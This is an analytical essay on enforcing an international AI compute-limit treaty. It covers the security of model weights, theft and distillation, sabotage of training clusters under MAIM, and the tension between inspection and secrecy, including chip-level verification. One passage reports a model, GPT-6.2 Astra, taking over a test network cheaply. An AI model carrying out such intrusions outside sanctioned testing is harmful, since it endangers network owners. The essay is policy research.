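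A frontier model's size makes its weights harder to steal. The weights fill terabytes, so if hardware limited the data leaving the building to 100 kilobytes a second, stealing a single terabyte would take about four months. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. They disagreed even more about the top security levels. One expert could believe that SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while another could believe that no system would seriously hinder the best-resourced states.

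### How secure are the weights now?

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies. There is little public evidence of what they have achieved since. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and that nobody publicly states which levels the laboratories have reached. Storing weights on laptops would not meet even SL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures required at the lower levels.

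SL5 does not appear to have been reached yet. A proposal by the team behind RAND's security levels, published by the American think tank IFP, calls for a national sprint to reach it. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for data centres at that level, dates from 2026. It would therefore be unwise to design a treaty on the assumption that a major state could not steal the weights.

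Attacks are also getting cheaper. RAND described its attackers by how many people they had, but GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's unguarded test network for a median cost of $168. An SL3 laboratory would probably be harder to break into, yet an operation that took a hundred specialists in 2024 may take fewer now.

Developers could protect a model much better if they accepted more limits on its use. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, they could already use proven technology to build very secure sites for running models. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They might suit a treaty better than today's market, because a developer that has stopped improving a model needs to change the software less often. But safety researchers would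 still need access to the model, and customers would still want to use it.

### Slowing a follower that trains its own model

Gan models how much diffusion helps a follower. Each month the follower advances through its own research and, through diffusion, closes a fixed share of the gap between itself and the leader. Suppose it stays six months behind, with 20 percent of its progress coming from its own research and 80 percent from diffusion. If the leader then halts, the follower closes about four months of the gap in the first six months. Closing the last two months of the gap takes another six, because the follower has less left to copy and must rely more on its own research.

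In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. In the example, δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, and u is 4, which gives 12 months. Without diffusion, the follower would need 30 months.

In Gan's full simulation, research also speeds up as compute grows and models improve. The follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion and catches a halted leader in 12.0 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which roughly represents chip restrictions, lengthens this to 13.3 months. Halving diffusion, which represents better security, lengthens it to 14.9 months.

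With those extra 2.9 months, deterring a breakout takes about a fifth less monitoring. Inspectors would have to produce a finding every 39 months on average instead of every 31.

These figures depend on assumptions. Gan calculates the 81 percent diffusion share from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both of which are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the simpler version of the model, the share would be 94 percent with a four-month lag and 58 percent with an eight-month lag. The comparison with chip restrictions also overstates the advantage of security, because halving diffusion takes effect immediately, whereas halving the growth of research capacity leaves the follower's initial research speed unchanged. When Gan compares 10 percent cuts in the follower's own research and in diffusion, each adds about 0.6 months.

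It is unclear whether security could halve diffusion. Some diffusion happens through published papers, which security can't prevent, and a follower may already have learned much of what it needs before the treaty starts. The rest is largely the spread of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. In May 2025 they held a workshop with 20 experts on protecting these insights. The experts worried most about people as a source of leaks. Employees reveal insights in casual conversation and conference talks, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The experts' example was the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

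The main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the lower levels, this means ordinary need-to-know rules. Protection against a leading state could require isolated and shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company could tolerate such rules more easily for its weights than for its ideas, because the weights can stay in one place while the people who use the ideas have to share them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights.

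A treaty would make research secrets a little easier to protect. If the leader stops capability research, it will produce few new secrets. It will then mainly need to protect its existing ones, which works only if it starts before they leak.

### What a stolen model does to the response window

A state that steals model weights can use the model immediately, so the theft is useful even if the state has only a small hidden cluster. The weights may also reveal some of the methods used to train the model. A state can apply a stolen training method to every model it builds afterwards, but it has to supply its own chips, data and engineers. Stolen methods are therefore most useful to a state that already has a large hidden cluster.

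Gan does not model theft separately, but the paper's case of equal rivals shows how theft could affect an agreement. A follower that steals the frontier model immediately matches a leader that has halted. Gan's main example treats being overtaken as decisive, so any further progress by the thief would decide the contest. The response window falls from 12 months to zero, and no amount of monitoring can deter the breakout.

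That is probably too pessimistic, because a tiny lead would rarely decide anything. Gan therefore also considers breakouts that are decisive only once they open a lead of a certain length. A six-month lead means as much progress as the leader would make in the first six months of full-speed development. Between rivals with equal capability and compute, an agreement cannot start if a six-month lead is decisive, because six months is shorter than the critical window of 6.9 months. It can start if a decisive lead takes twelve months. Halving the cost of monitoring would also let an agreement start in the six-month case, because it cuts the critical window to about 3.4 months.

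A thief with fewer chips would advance more slowly. The table extends Gan's formula to such a thief, assuming that a six-month lead is decisive and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. The last column gives the time for a rival that starts six months behind and gets neither weights nor ideas from the leader.

| Rival's compute, relative to the leader's | Months to a decisive lead with the stolen model | Months without theft or diffusion |
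|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 25% | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| 1.7% | 24.7 | 32.1 |

Theft makes an otherwise workable agreement impossible only in the top row, where it shortens the window to less than 6.9 months. The bottom row matches the research capacity of Gan's follower. With the usual diffusion but no theft, that follower would need about 28 months, so stealing the model saves it less than four months. It would spend most of the time waiting for enough chips to do its own research.

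A secret programme could use only the chips that inspectors had missed, so a thief would probably be well below the top row. This suggests that chip monitoring and weight security can partly substitute for each other. If inspectors can keep hidden clusters small, a stolen model gives the thief little more than equality, so the weights need far less protection than they would if large clusters could stay hidden.

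The table leaves out what a thief can do with the model without improving it. If the model is already good at breaking into networks, the thief can use it to attack right away. Even if the theft only brought a lagging state level with the leader, that could be a large gain for that state, and the leader's defenders would lose any advantage they had from holding the better model.

The leader might not know about the theft either. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most capable attackers go undiscovered for years. A government could then believe that it had 12 months to respond to a breakout when it had six, and set its monitoring accordingly. Even if it discovered the theft, it could not take the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

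### What weight security leaves open

A follower can learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing model's outputs, which requires only the access any paying customer has. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks, and SL3 requires a limit on the number of queries from one account. A state could get around that limit by opening many accounts. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that they were very unsure how well such attacks would work, now or later.

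Distillation is also hard to prove, because developers use it on their own models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this partly to better algorithms, including distillation from models that reason step by step, but this doesn't establish whose models were distilled. A compute limit still applies to distillation, because the imitator has to carry out a training run. However, distillation could reduce the compute needed enough for that run to fit under the limit or on a small hidden cluster.

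The leader could stop most distillation by withdrawing its best model from the public, but it would lose the revenue, and its own citizens and companies would lose access to the model.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them, and RAND notes that securing the remaining copies is pointless. If open models are four to six months behind the frontier, as British officials reported, then a follower that steals the best closed model gains only those months over what it can download for free. A treaty that halted the frontier but let open developers catch up to it would shrink that gain further. Negotiators who want weight security to matter would also have to restrict new open-weight releases, which have many legitimate users.

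An engineer who changes jobs can't memorise terabytes of weights but can remember how to train a better model. Experts in the RAND workshop judged that even amateurs could exploit former employees, so a foreign state certainly could, and it could also just hire them. Tracking researchers' employment, as the MIRI draft proposes, might reveal a group of them moving to an unexplained project but would not erase what they know.

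Security does nothing to stop a leader from breaking out with its own weights, and may even help it do so, because a follower can no longer copy the leader's progress. In Gan's simpler model, a leader advancing at a steady speed settles at a lead inversely proportional to diffusion, so halving diffusion would let the six-month lead in the example above grow towards twelve months. The follower would have good reason to see the leader's security programme as preparation for a breakout.

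### Would the follower still sign?

The main objection to relying on security is that it could widen the leader's advantage. A treaty that freezes both programmes would then hold the follower in a worse position, so the follower would have less reason to join.

Gan notes that a longer window and a more lopsided race would have opposite effects, but does not link the two. In a rough test using the paper's formulas, halving diffusion raises the margin by which the follower's window exceeds the critical window from five months to eight, provided the two sides would still split control equally in a race. If security also raised the leader's expected share from 50 to 57 percent, the critical window would rise to 9.8 months, erasing the three-month gain. Above that share, security would leave the margin smaller than before, and at about 68 percent the agreement could not start at all.

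Judging by the same numbers, the objection seems stronger about keeping the agreement than about joining it, since a follower might sign for lack of a better option and then have more reason to cheat. When the leader's share is 57 percent, the follower's gain from the agreement over an open race falls only from 1.5 to 1.42, because the better-protected leader would also do better in the race. But the follower's gain from a successful secret breakout, compared with complying, rises from 0.7 to 0.95.

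The leader may be the first to lose interest in an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if the United States kept its lead through strict chip export controls and very strong weight security. The US government could then regulate its own companies without fearing that frontier development would happen elsewhere. But that period might be short. In Gan's simulation, the leader can pause alone for 12.0 months before the follower overtakes it with the usual diffusion, and for 15.2 months with half the diffusion. A leader that needed several years to make its systems safe would still need an agreement.

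The follower is better off if the leader shares some of what it has secured in exchange for restraint, as in Stafford and Trager's pact. This works only if the leader controls what it shares, because a follower that can steal the leader's discoveries has no reason to promise restraint to get them. Strong security would therefore give the leader something to offer.

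## Do protected training clusters help the party that complies or the party that cheats?

A complying party has to protect its training clusters as well as its model weights. Otherwise, a cheater could destroy the clusters once its breach is discovered, and the complier couldn't carry out its threat to resume development. But the same walls and air defences would protect a cheater's clusters just as well, so it could finish a forbidden training run even after being discovered. Missile shields raised the same problem in nuclear strategy, because they also protected an attacker from retaliation.

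### The case for leaving clusters exposed

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known argument against protection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because it would fear both the rival's victory and the rival's loss of control. It would start with covert interference in training runs and, if that failed, escalate to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

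Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies mainly on the threat of making an AI project fail. MAIM therefore depends on rivals being able to reach the training clusters, so its supporters want states to avoid hardening them.

MAIM was proposed for an AI race without a treaty, but in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) present it as a route to a treaty. They argue that wary governments would be unlikely to accept a halt in development without some way to detect and stop violations. States could begin with their own spies and cyber forces and add inspections later.

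Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as described, with the United States as the leader. Delaney multiplies the probabilities that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent), that China then delays the American project by at least six months through sabotage (60 percent), and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

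### What sabotage assumes

A state can sabotage only a project it has noticed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are a poor guide to a rival's progress, since better algorithms can matter as much. A government might miss a breakthrough, or it might attack chips bought for a national cloud service because it mistook them for a bid for dominance. It is also unclear when to act, because AI systems get better at AI research gradually, as David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no humans involved. Abecassis replies that this might leave too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between that stage and superintelligence, and that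 a vague line can still deter.

A compute limit removes much of this difficulty. A training run above the ceiling is a breach whatever the model can do, and so is an undeclared cluster. The MIRI essay recommends drawing the line earlier, at chip factories and large data centres. It also argues that MAIM is circular because states would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Under a treaty, states grant inspection rights when they sign. The remaining problem is finding hidden sites, and a small site may need no protection beyond secrecy.

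Sabotage must also do enough damage. According to the MIRI essay, it would probably delay a project rather than stop it, because developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects continue more slowly. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that fixing this would take time and money away from research.

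A delay may be enough for a treaty, because the complying party can use the time to restart its own programme. Delaney counts a six-month delay as success, which would be half the response window at the start of Gan's example.

Critics also doubt that anyone could tell who was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a country under nuclear attack knows whom to strike back at, while an AI-run cyberattack could imitate another state's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so the risk of losing the project deters a state whether or not it could identify the saboteur. (An earlier public version of the argument, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, did promise that dangerous projects would "provoke retaliation".)

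Their answer is reasonable for a cheater's cluster but doesn't help a party that complies. If someone wrecks a legal cluster, its owner has to decide whether the treaty partner did it. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. A third country could therefore ruin an agreement that both parties were keeping. This is a good reason to protect legal clusters, at least against attackers who want to stay anonymous.

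The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. According to Wildeford and Delaney, American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might deter sabotage. Mazarr quotes a warning from an earlier, co-written RAND critique about "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other for the moment to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that an agreed sequence of responses, from mild to severe, would reduce it.

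That is a fair defence of MAIM in a race, but a treaty is supposed to end the race, so any danger of war from enforcing it by sabotage is a drawback of the treaty. The danger may be smaller when the target is secret, because its owner cannot easily complain about losing something it denied having. When Israel bombed a secret reactor in Syria in 2007, Syria denied that the site had been a reactor and did not retaliate. But Syria was much weaker than Israel, and neither the United States nor China would be much weaker than its attacker.

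### The case for protection

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely and keep up with each other's progress. They would also disperse, harden and actively defend their AI infrastructure, and add spare capacity, to make it difficult to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI ecosystem, partly to deter conflict.

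Much of the disagreement is about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to produce usable weapons. If so, no single moment would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, possibly soon after the research began. If Mazarr is right, a cheater would also gain less from breaching a compute limit, and the treaty would need less enforcement of any kind.

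They also interpret fortification differently. If a state fortified its project and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of its hostile intentions. Under a treaty, a complying state that fortified its clusters for an honest restart could also look hostile, unless the treaty specified how much protection was allowed.

### When hardening undoes deterrence

In Gan's game, the victim of a breach cannot stop the cheater's programme. Suppose instead that the victim's only response is sabotage, perhaps because it thinks an open race is too dangerous. The payoffs are still 2.5 for mutual compliance, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1.0 for a race. Assume that a cheater whose cluster is disabled in time gets the race payoff.

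If q is the chance of detecting the breach in time and d is the chance that sabotage then works, q × d has to reach 32 percent, the same threshold that detection alone had to reach in Gan's game.

With q at 50 percent and d at 80 percent, the combined chance is 40 percent. Cheating then has an average payoff of 2.32, which is less than the payoff from complying. If the cheater hardens its cluster and d falls to 50 percent, the combined chance falls to 25 percent and the average payoff from cheating rises to 2.65. Cheating is now the better choice, even though the inspectors are as good as before. With q still at 50 percent, the two payoffs are equal when d is about 64 percent.

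Better detection could make up for the hardening, but the chance of detection would have to reach 64 percent, and at Gan's prices neither country would pay for that. The most monitoring either would accept gives a 49 percent chance of detection over a 12-month window, slightly less than the example assumes. At that level, sabotage has to work about 65 percent of the time.

The result also depends heavily on how much a sabotaged cheater loses. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well take the risk. Suppose that after the sabotage both countries go back to complying, and the cheater has lost only the extra 0.6 it spent on development. Its payoff is then 1.9, and the combined chance of detection and successful sabotage has to reach 54 percent to deter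 it. With detection at 50 percent, even sabotage that never failed would not be enough. Deterrence would also require a further penalty, such as sanctions or the loss of legal chips.

### Four combinations of protected and exposed clusters

A complier that can restart its own training as well as sabotage the cheater's has two ways to respond to a breach, but its own clusters then become a target. Suppose inspectors find half of all breaches in time, and an attack succeeds 80 percent of the time against an exposed cluster and 50 percent of the time against a protected one. Once a breach is found, each side tries to disable the other's cluster. The response fails only if the complier loses its cluster and the cheater keeps its own. Otherwise, the cheater gets the race payoff.

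| Clusters | Quality of the response once inspectors find a breach | Incentive to breach (complying pays 2.50) | Incentive to strike first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both exposed | Works 84% of the time, mostly through sabotage | Cheating pays 2.28 | Strong for both, since whoever waits may lose its cluster |
| Both protected | Works 75% of the time | Cheating pays 2.38 | Weaker, because attacks often fail |
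| Only the complier's protected | Works 90% of the time, and the complier can wait for better evidence | Cheating pays 2.21 | Weak for the complier, and the cheater gains little by attacking |
| Only the cheater's protected | Works 60% of the time | Cheating pays 2.54 | Strong, since the cheater can remove the threat to restart and the complier wants to attack before the protection is finished |

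Cheating is worthwhile only in the last row. The margins depend on invented numbers, but in this model deterrence is always strongest when only the complier's cluster is protected and weakest when only the cheater's is.

The comparison between the first two rows depends more on the assumed success rate of attacks. Protecting both sides weakens deterrence here because the protection is only moderately good, so the complier often loses its cluster and often fails to disable the cheater's. If attacks on protected clusters worked 20 percent of the time instead of 50, the response would work 84 percent of the time, the same as with both clusters exposed. The complier could usually restart, and neither side would gain much by striking first.

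This argument for strong protection assumes that the victim would be willing to restart. If the victim considered a race too dangerous, it would have to rely on sabotage again, which would succeed only one time in five against a strongly protected cluster. Negotiators therefore need to know which response they are counting on before they decide how much protection to allow.

The example also assumes that losing both clusters is equivalent to a race and that the two attacks succeed or fail independently. It leaves out the risk that an open attack on a legal cluster could bring the complier's allies into the conflict and turn a secret breach into a war.

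### Can an agreement protect only the legal clusters?

When two countries sign a treaty, neither knows which of them will cheat, so the text can't protect only the honest one, but it can distinguish between declared and undeclared clusters. The promise Mazarr proposes not to attack AI programmes could apply only to declared sites that are open to inspection. India and Pakistan made a similar promise in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992.

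One advantage of a promise not to attack declared clusters is that it would end immediately if a government expelled the inspectors from its cluster and started a forbidden run there, whereas a bunker would go on protecting the run. But a state that was already breaking the treaty might break the promise too, so compliers would also want physical protection.

Compliers may get most of their protection from having many clusters. Suppose a complier has ten declared clusters at separate sites, all exposed, and an attack on each independently has an 80 percent chance of success. The chance of losing all ten is about 11 percent, while a cheater with a single hidden cluster has an 80 percent chance of losing it once it is found. If only one of the complier's sites survived, with 100,000 chips, it would still be ten times the size of a hidden cluster with 10,000. Mazarr's objection to MAIM that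 there would be hundreds of targets therefore favours the complier when the breach is small and secret.

This protection has limits. A flaw in software that all ten sites use could disable them together. The MIRI draft would also require countries to consolidate their chips in monitored clusters, and fewer sites are easier to attack as well as to inspect. And if a government broke out openly with all its declared clusters, it would get the same protection from having many sites. The other side would then have to rely mainly on restarting.

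MAIM's supporters want data centres built away from cities, and Delaney explains that an attack would then kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation. This makes threats against clusters more credible, including a cheater's threats against legal clusters. A cheater would have reason to put its hidden cluster in a city, where it would stand out less and its rival would hesitate to bomb it.

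Delaney also suggests that states which prefer MAIM to an American race should stop short of RAND's highest security level. Rivals could then use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But a treaty would need roughly that highest level to keep a major state from stealing the weights. A treaty might avoid this trade-off by securing a cluster's data while leaving its power supply under the inspectors' control, so they could stop a forbidden run without access to the weights.

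Under joint custody, staff from both countries would live at each declared cluster, so neither government could easily attack the site without endangering its own people. After a breach, the complying country would want to restart its clusters. The cheater could block this if both countries had to agree, but a host able to restart alone could also use the site to cheat. One compromise would let the host act alone, but only after breaking seals that would alert the other country immediately. An honest host would then lose little time, and no host could secretly break out at a declared site.

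Patell and Guest proposed keeping chips in a third country as security for a promise of restraint. This would protect the chips from any state unwilling to attack the host, and it would keep their owner from hardening them in preparation for a breach. But a complier would need the host's permission to use the chips for a restart, perhaps while the cheater was threatening the host. A small country that traded with both powers might prefer to let nobody use them. The arrangement therefore seems better at restraining a cheater than at preserving a complier's ability to restart.

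### How proposed treaties would respond to a violator

The MIRI draft relies on being able to reach a violator's hardware. In a post explaining the draft, MIRI describes a sequence that starts with sanctions, moves to cyberattacks on the prohibited project, and ends with the coalition seizing, disabling or, in extreme cases, destroying the chips. The same steps apply to members and to countries that never joined.

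Starting gently reduces the risk of war but takes time. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run at a hundred times the MIRI limit in about four months. If the coalition waited half a year for sanctions to fail before starting cyberattacks, the training would already be finished. The coalition would then have to stop the cheater from using the model, and copies of the weights are easier to hide than a cluster. The MIRI essay mentions a much quicker response that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, when he wrote that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". An airstrike would save months but leave no time to correct a mistaken accusation.

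MIRI's precedents are North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and faced severe sanctions, and Iran, whose nuclear programme other states repeatedly sabotaged. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. Both countries were also much weaker than the states opposing them, so they are better evidence about enforcing a compute limit against a small country than against one of the agreement's two main members.

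Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China make an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040. As Gan describes it, both countries would declare their computing power and train models only in audited clusters. Gan's test of such a pause depends on the complier being able to restart development if the other side cheats, so the complier's clusters have to survive, but it doesn't matter how well the cheater protects its own. MIRI sees the same response as a way for the treaty to fail, warning that states unsure of stopping a violator may abandon the agreement and race. In Gan's model, the expectation that they would do so deters cheating.

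A member that wanted to leave the MIRI agreement would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. If it obeyed, only the remaining members would have the means to restart, which is the most favourable row of the table. But a great power leaving in order to race would have little reason to neutralise its clusters first. Its rival would have to choose between attacking clusters that had been legal until then and restarting its own.

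## Does better security make inspection easier or harder?

The locks, guards and encryption that keep spies away from model weights and training clusters can also keep inspectors away, which could make a compute limit harder to check. But security could also make checking easier, because a state with well-protected secrets has less to fear from letting inspectors in. Governments have faced the same tension between security and inspection in arms control for a century, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses it to explain why so few treaties exist.

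### How much can a state afford to show?

Coe and Vaynman find that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for the shortage of arms treaties, doesn't fully account for it. A state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect whatever it likes, and both would then save the cost of an arms race. Yet states nearly always refuse to allow such inspections.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. The first state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in new weapons. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher still discovers it with probability τ, which is higher when monitors are present. Keeping the agreement saves the two states a total of S. The first state can be relied on to comply if

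δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

G is the gain from having the new weapons instead of getting caught, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating comes to light. The right side is what it expects to gain by cheating, minus the cost. Suppose λ is 20 percent, S is 3, k is 0.5 and G is 10. Ignoring the discount, the watcher must discover at least 38 percent of failed attempts. If G rises to 15, it must discover at least 79 percent.

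This minimum is the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, because monitors looking for weapons also learn other things, such as how well a base is defended. If the monitoring state learns enough, it does better by attacking or racing than by keeping the agreement. The other state foresees this and keeps the monitors out. Coe and Vaynman call this maximum the security requirement.

If satellites and spies can provide the minimum monitoring by themselves, the states can make an agreement without inspectors. If they can't, the states can still agree on inspections as long as the minimum is below the maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, the states won't reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum, and the states could reach an agreement however tempting it was to cheat.

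Gan's payoffs allow a rough estimate of the harm a leak does. Suppose that inspections expose enough secrets to cut one state's share of the disputed control from 50 to 45 percent, both under the agreement and in a race, while a successful breakout would still win everything. That state's payoff from complying falls from 2.5 to 2.32, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 32 to 38 percent. The inspections would have to raise the chance of detection by six percentage points just to offset their own leaks. If both states leaked equally, their shares would stay at 50 percent and this effect would disappear, so the problem is worst for a state with more to hide than its rival.

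### Iraq, battleships and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman claim that there would otherwise have been no war. This is hard to test, but the case shows that protecting other secrets can make a state look as if it is hiding weapons.

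Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor them. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because a civilian factory could switch to bombers and a conscript could go back to his regiment. France wanted inspectors to check Germany, but Britain refused to accept any because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. Britain had promised to defend France, and its ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise.

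In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles. It later realised that it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have visited its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor at the exit showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Some designers of AI verification now want a similar sensor for training runs.

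### Which technologies can states inspect?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why states limit some technologies and not others when nearly all have civilian uses. They compare 24 military technologies on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely armies and the economy use them. Wide use makes inspection riskier because inspectors see more that is unrelated to the treaty.

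| | Few uses, mostly kept apart | Many uses, mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: several agreements | Warships: agreements that rely mainly on intelligence |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the dead zone, and anti-satellite weapons fell into it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban these weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so only close inspection could have shown what a spacecraft was for. But by then satellites guided armies and carried commercial traffic, and the Reagan administration decided that inspection would risk disclosing too much about them.

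AI chips are not among the 24 technologies, because Vaynman and Volpe leave out components. By their criteria, though, a large training cluster would probably be in the dead zone. The building is easy to recognise, but it is hard to tell what the chips inside are doing, because the same chips can serve a chatbot, analyse intelligence and train a forbidden model within a single day. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) is a little more hopeful and places such clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. But he points out that an inspector who counts chips and measures their use would also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

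States could make clusters easier to inspect by separating military work from civilian work. The history of missile treaties gives this idea some support. The superpowers failed to freeze long-range missiles in 1964 but limited them in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the missiles had moved into silos while the rockets stayed on launch pads. Both changes probably helped, but only the second suggests something for a compute treaty to require. If military work had its own clusters, inspectors could examine the civilian ones without coming across it. The military clusters would still need checking, and states would lose the savings that come from sharing chips.

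### A chip that reports only compliance

Good security lets a state admit more inspectors because there is less for them to steal. If the weights are encrypted and nobody can plug in a device unsupervised, an inspector walking through the data center sees only racks and cables. But inspectors still need some evidence of how the chips have been used, and they would learn a great deal about the laboratory's methods from an ordinary activity log.

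*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting the evidence from the chips themselves. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a small second chip, the guarantee processor, and would communicate with the outside world through it. During a training run, the guarantee processors would record how much arithmetic their AI chips did. They would exchange these records in encrypted form, add them up across the cluster and compare the total with the limit. Inspectors would receive one signed statement, for example that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but would not learn the exact figure, the data or the weights.

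One such statement would not rule out other, unreported runs. The chips might therefore also have to certify that no run on them had ever passed the limit. The guarantee processors would then have to detect when a new run continued an old one. Otherwise, a developer could split a forbidden run into smaller, permitted ones.

The signature depends on a secret key inside the case, so the case matters as much as the electronics. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a tamper-evident case sufficient for verification. Such a case shows that someone has opened it, and a state could not open thousands without inspectors noticing. A chip that must keep obeying a rule after its owner turns hostile needs a tamper-responsive case, which permanently disables the chip when someone tries to break in.

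Both governments would also have to trust the design. China would be unlikely to rely on an American security chip, especially since the US National Security Agency is suspected of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. Each bloc could also make the cases for the other's chips, since it would want those cases to be hard to open.

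In April 2025 the complete device was only a design. Some commercial AI chips could already encrypt their work and certify their own configuration, but not yet for jobs that used several chips. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were developing software to record how a model was trained, and a prototype measured a chip's power use from outside. Petrie and Aarne estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to build guarantee processors into all the leading chips, and that the new chips would take roughly another three or four years to replace the old ones. Adding the device to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could separate it from the chip more easily. Daley wrote in August 2026 that researchers had measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that doing so against a hostile state was still conjecture.

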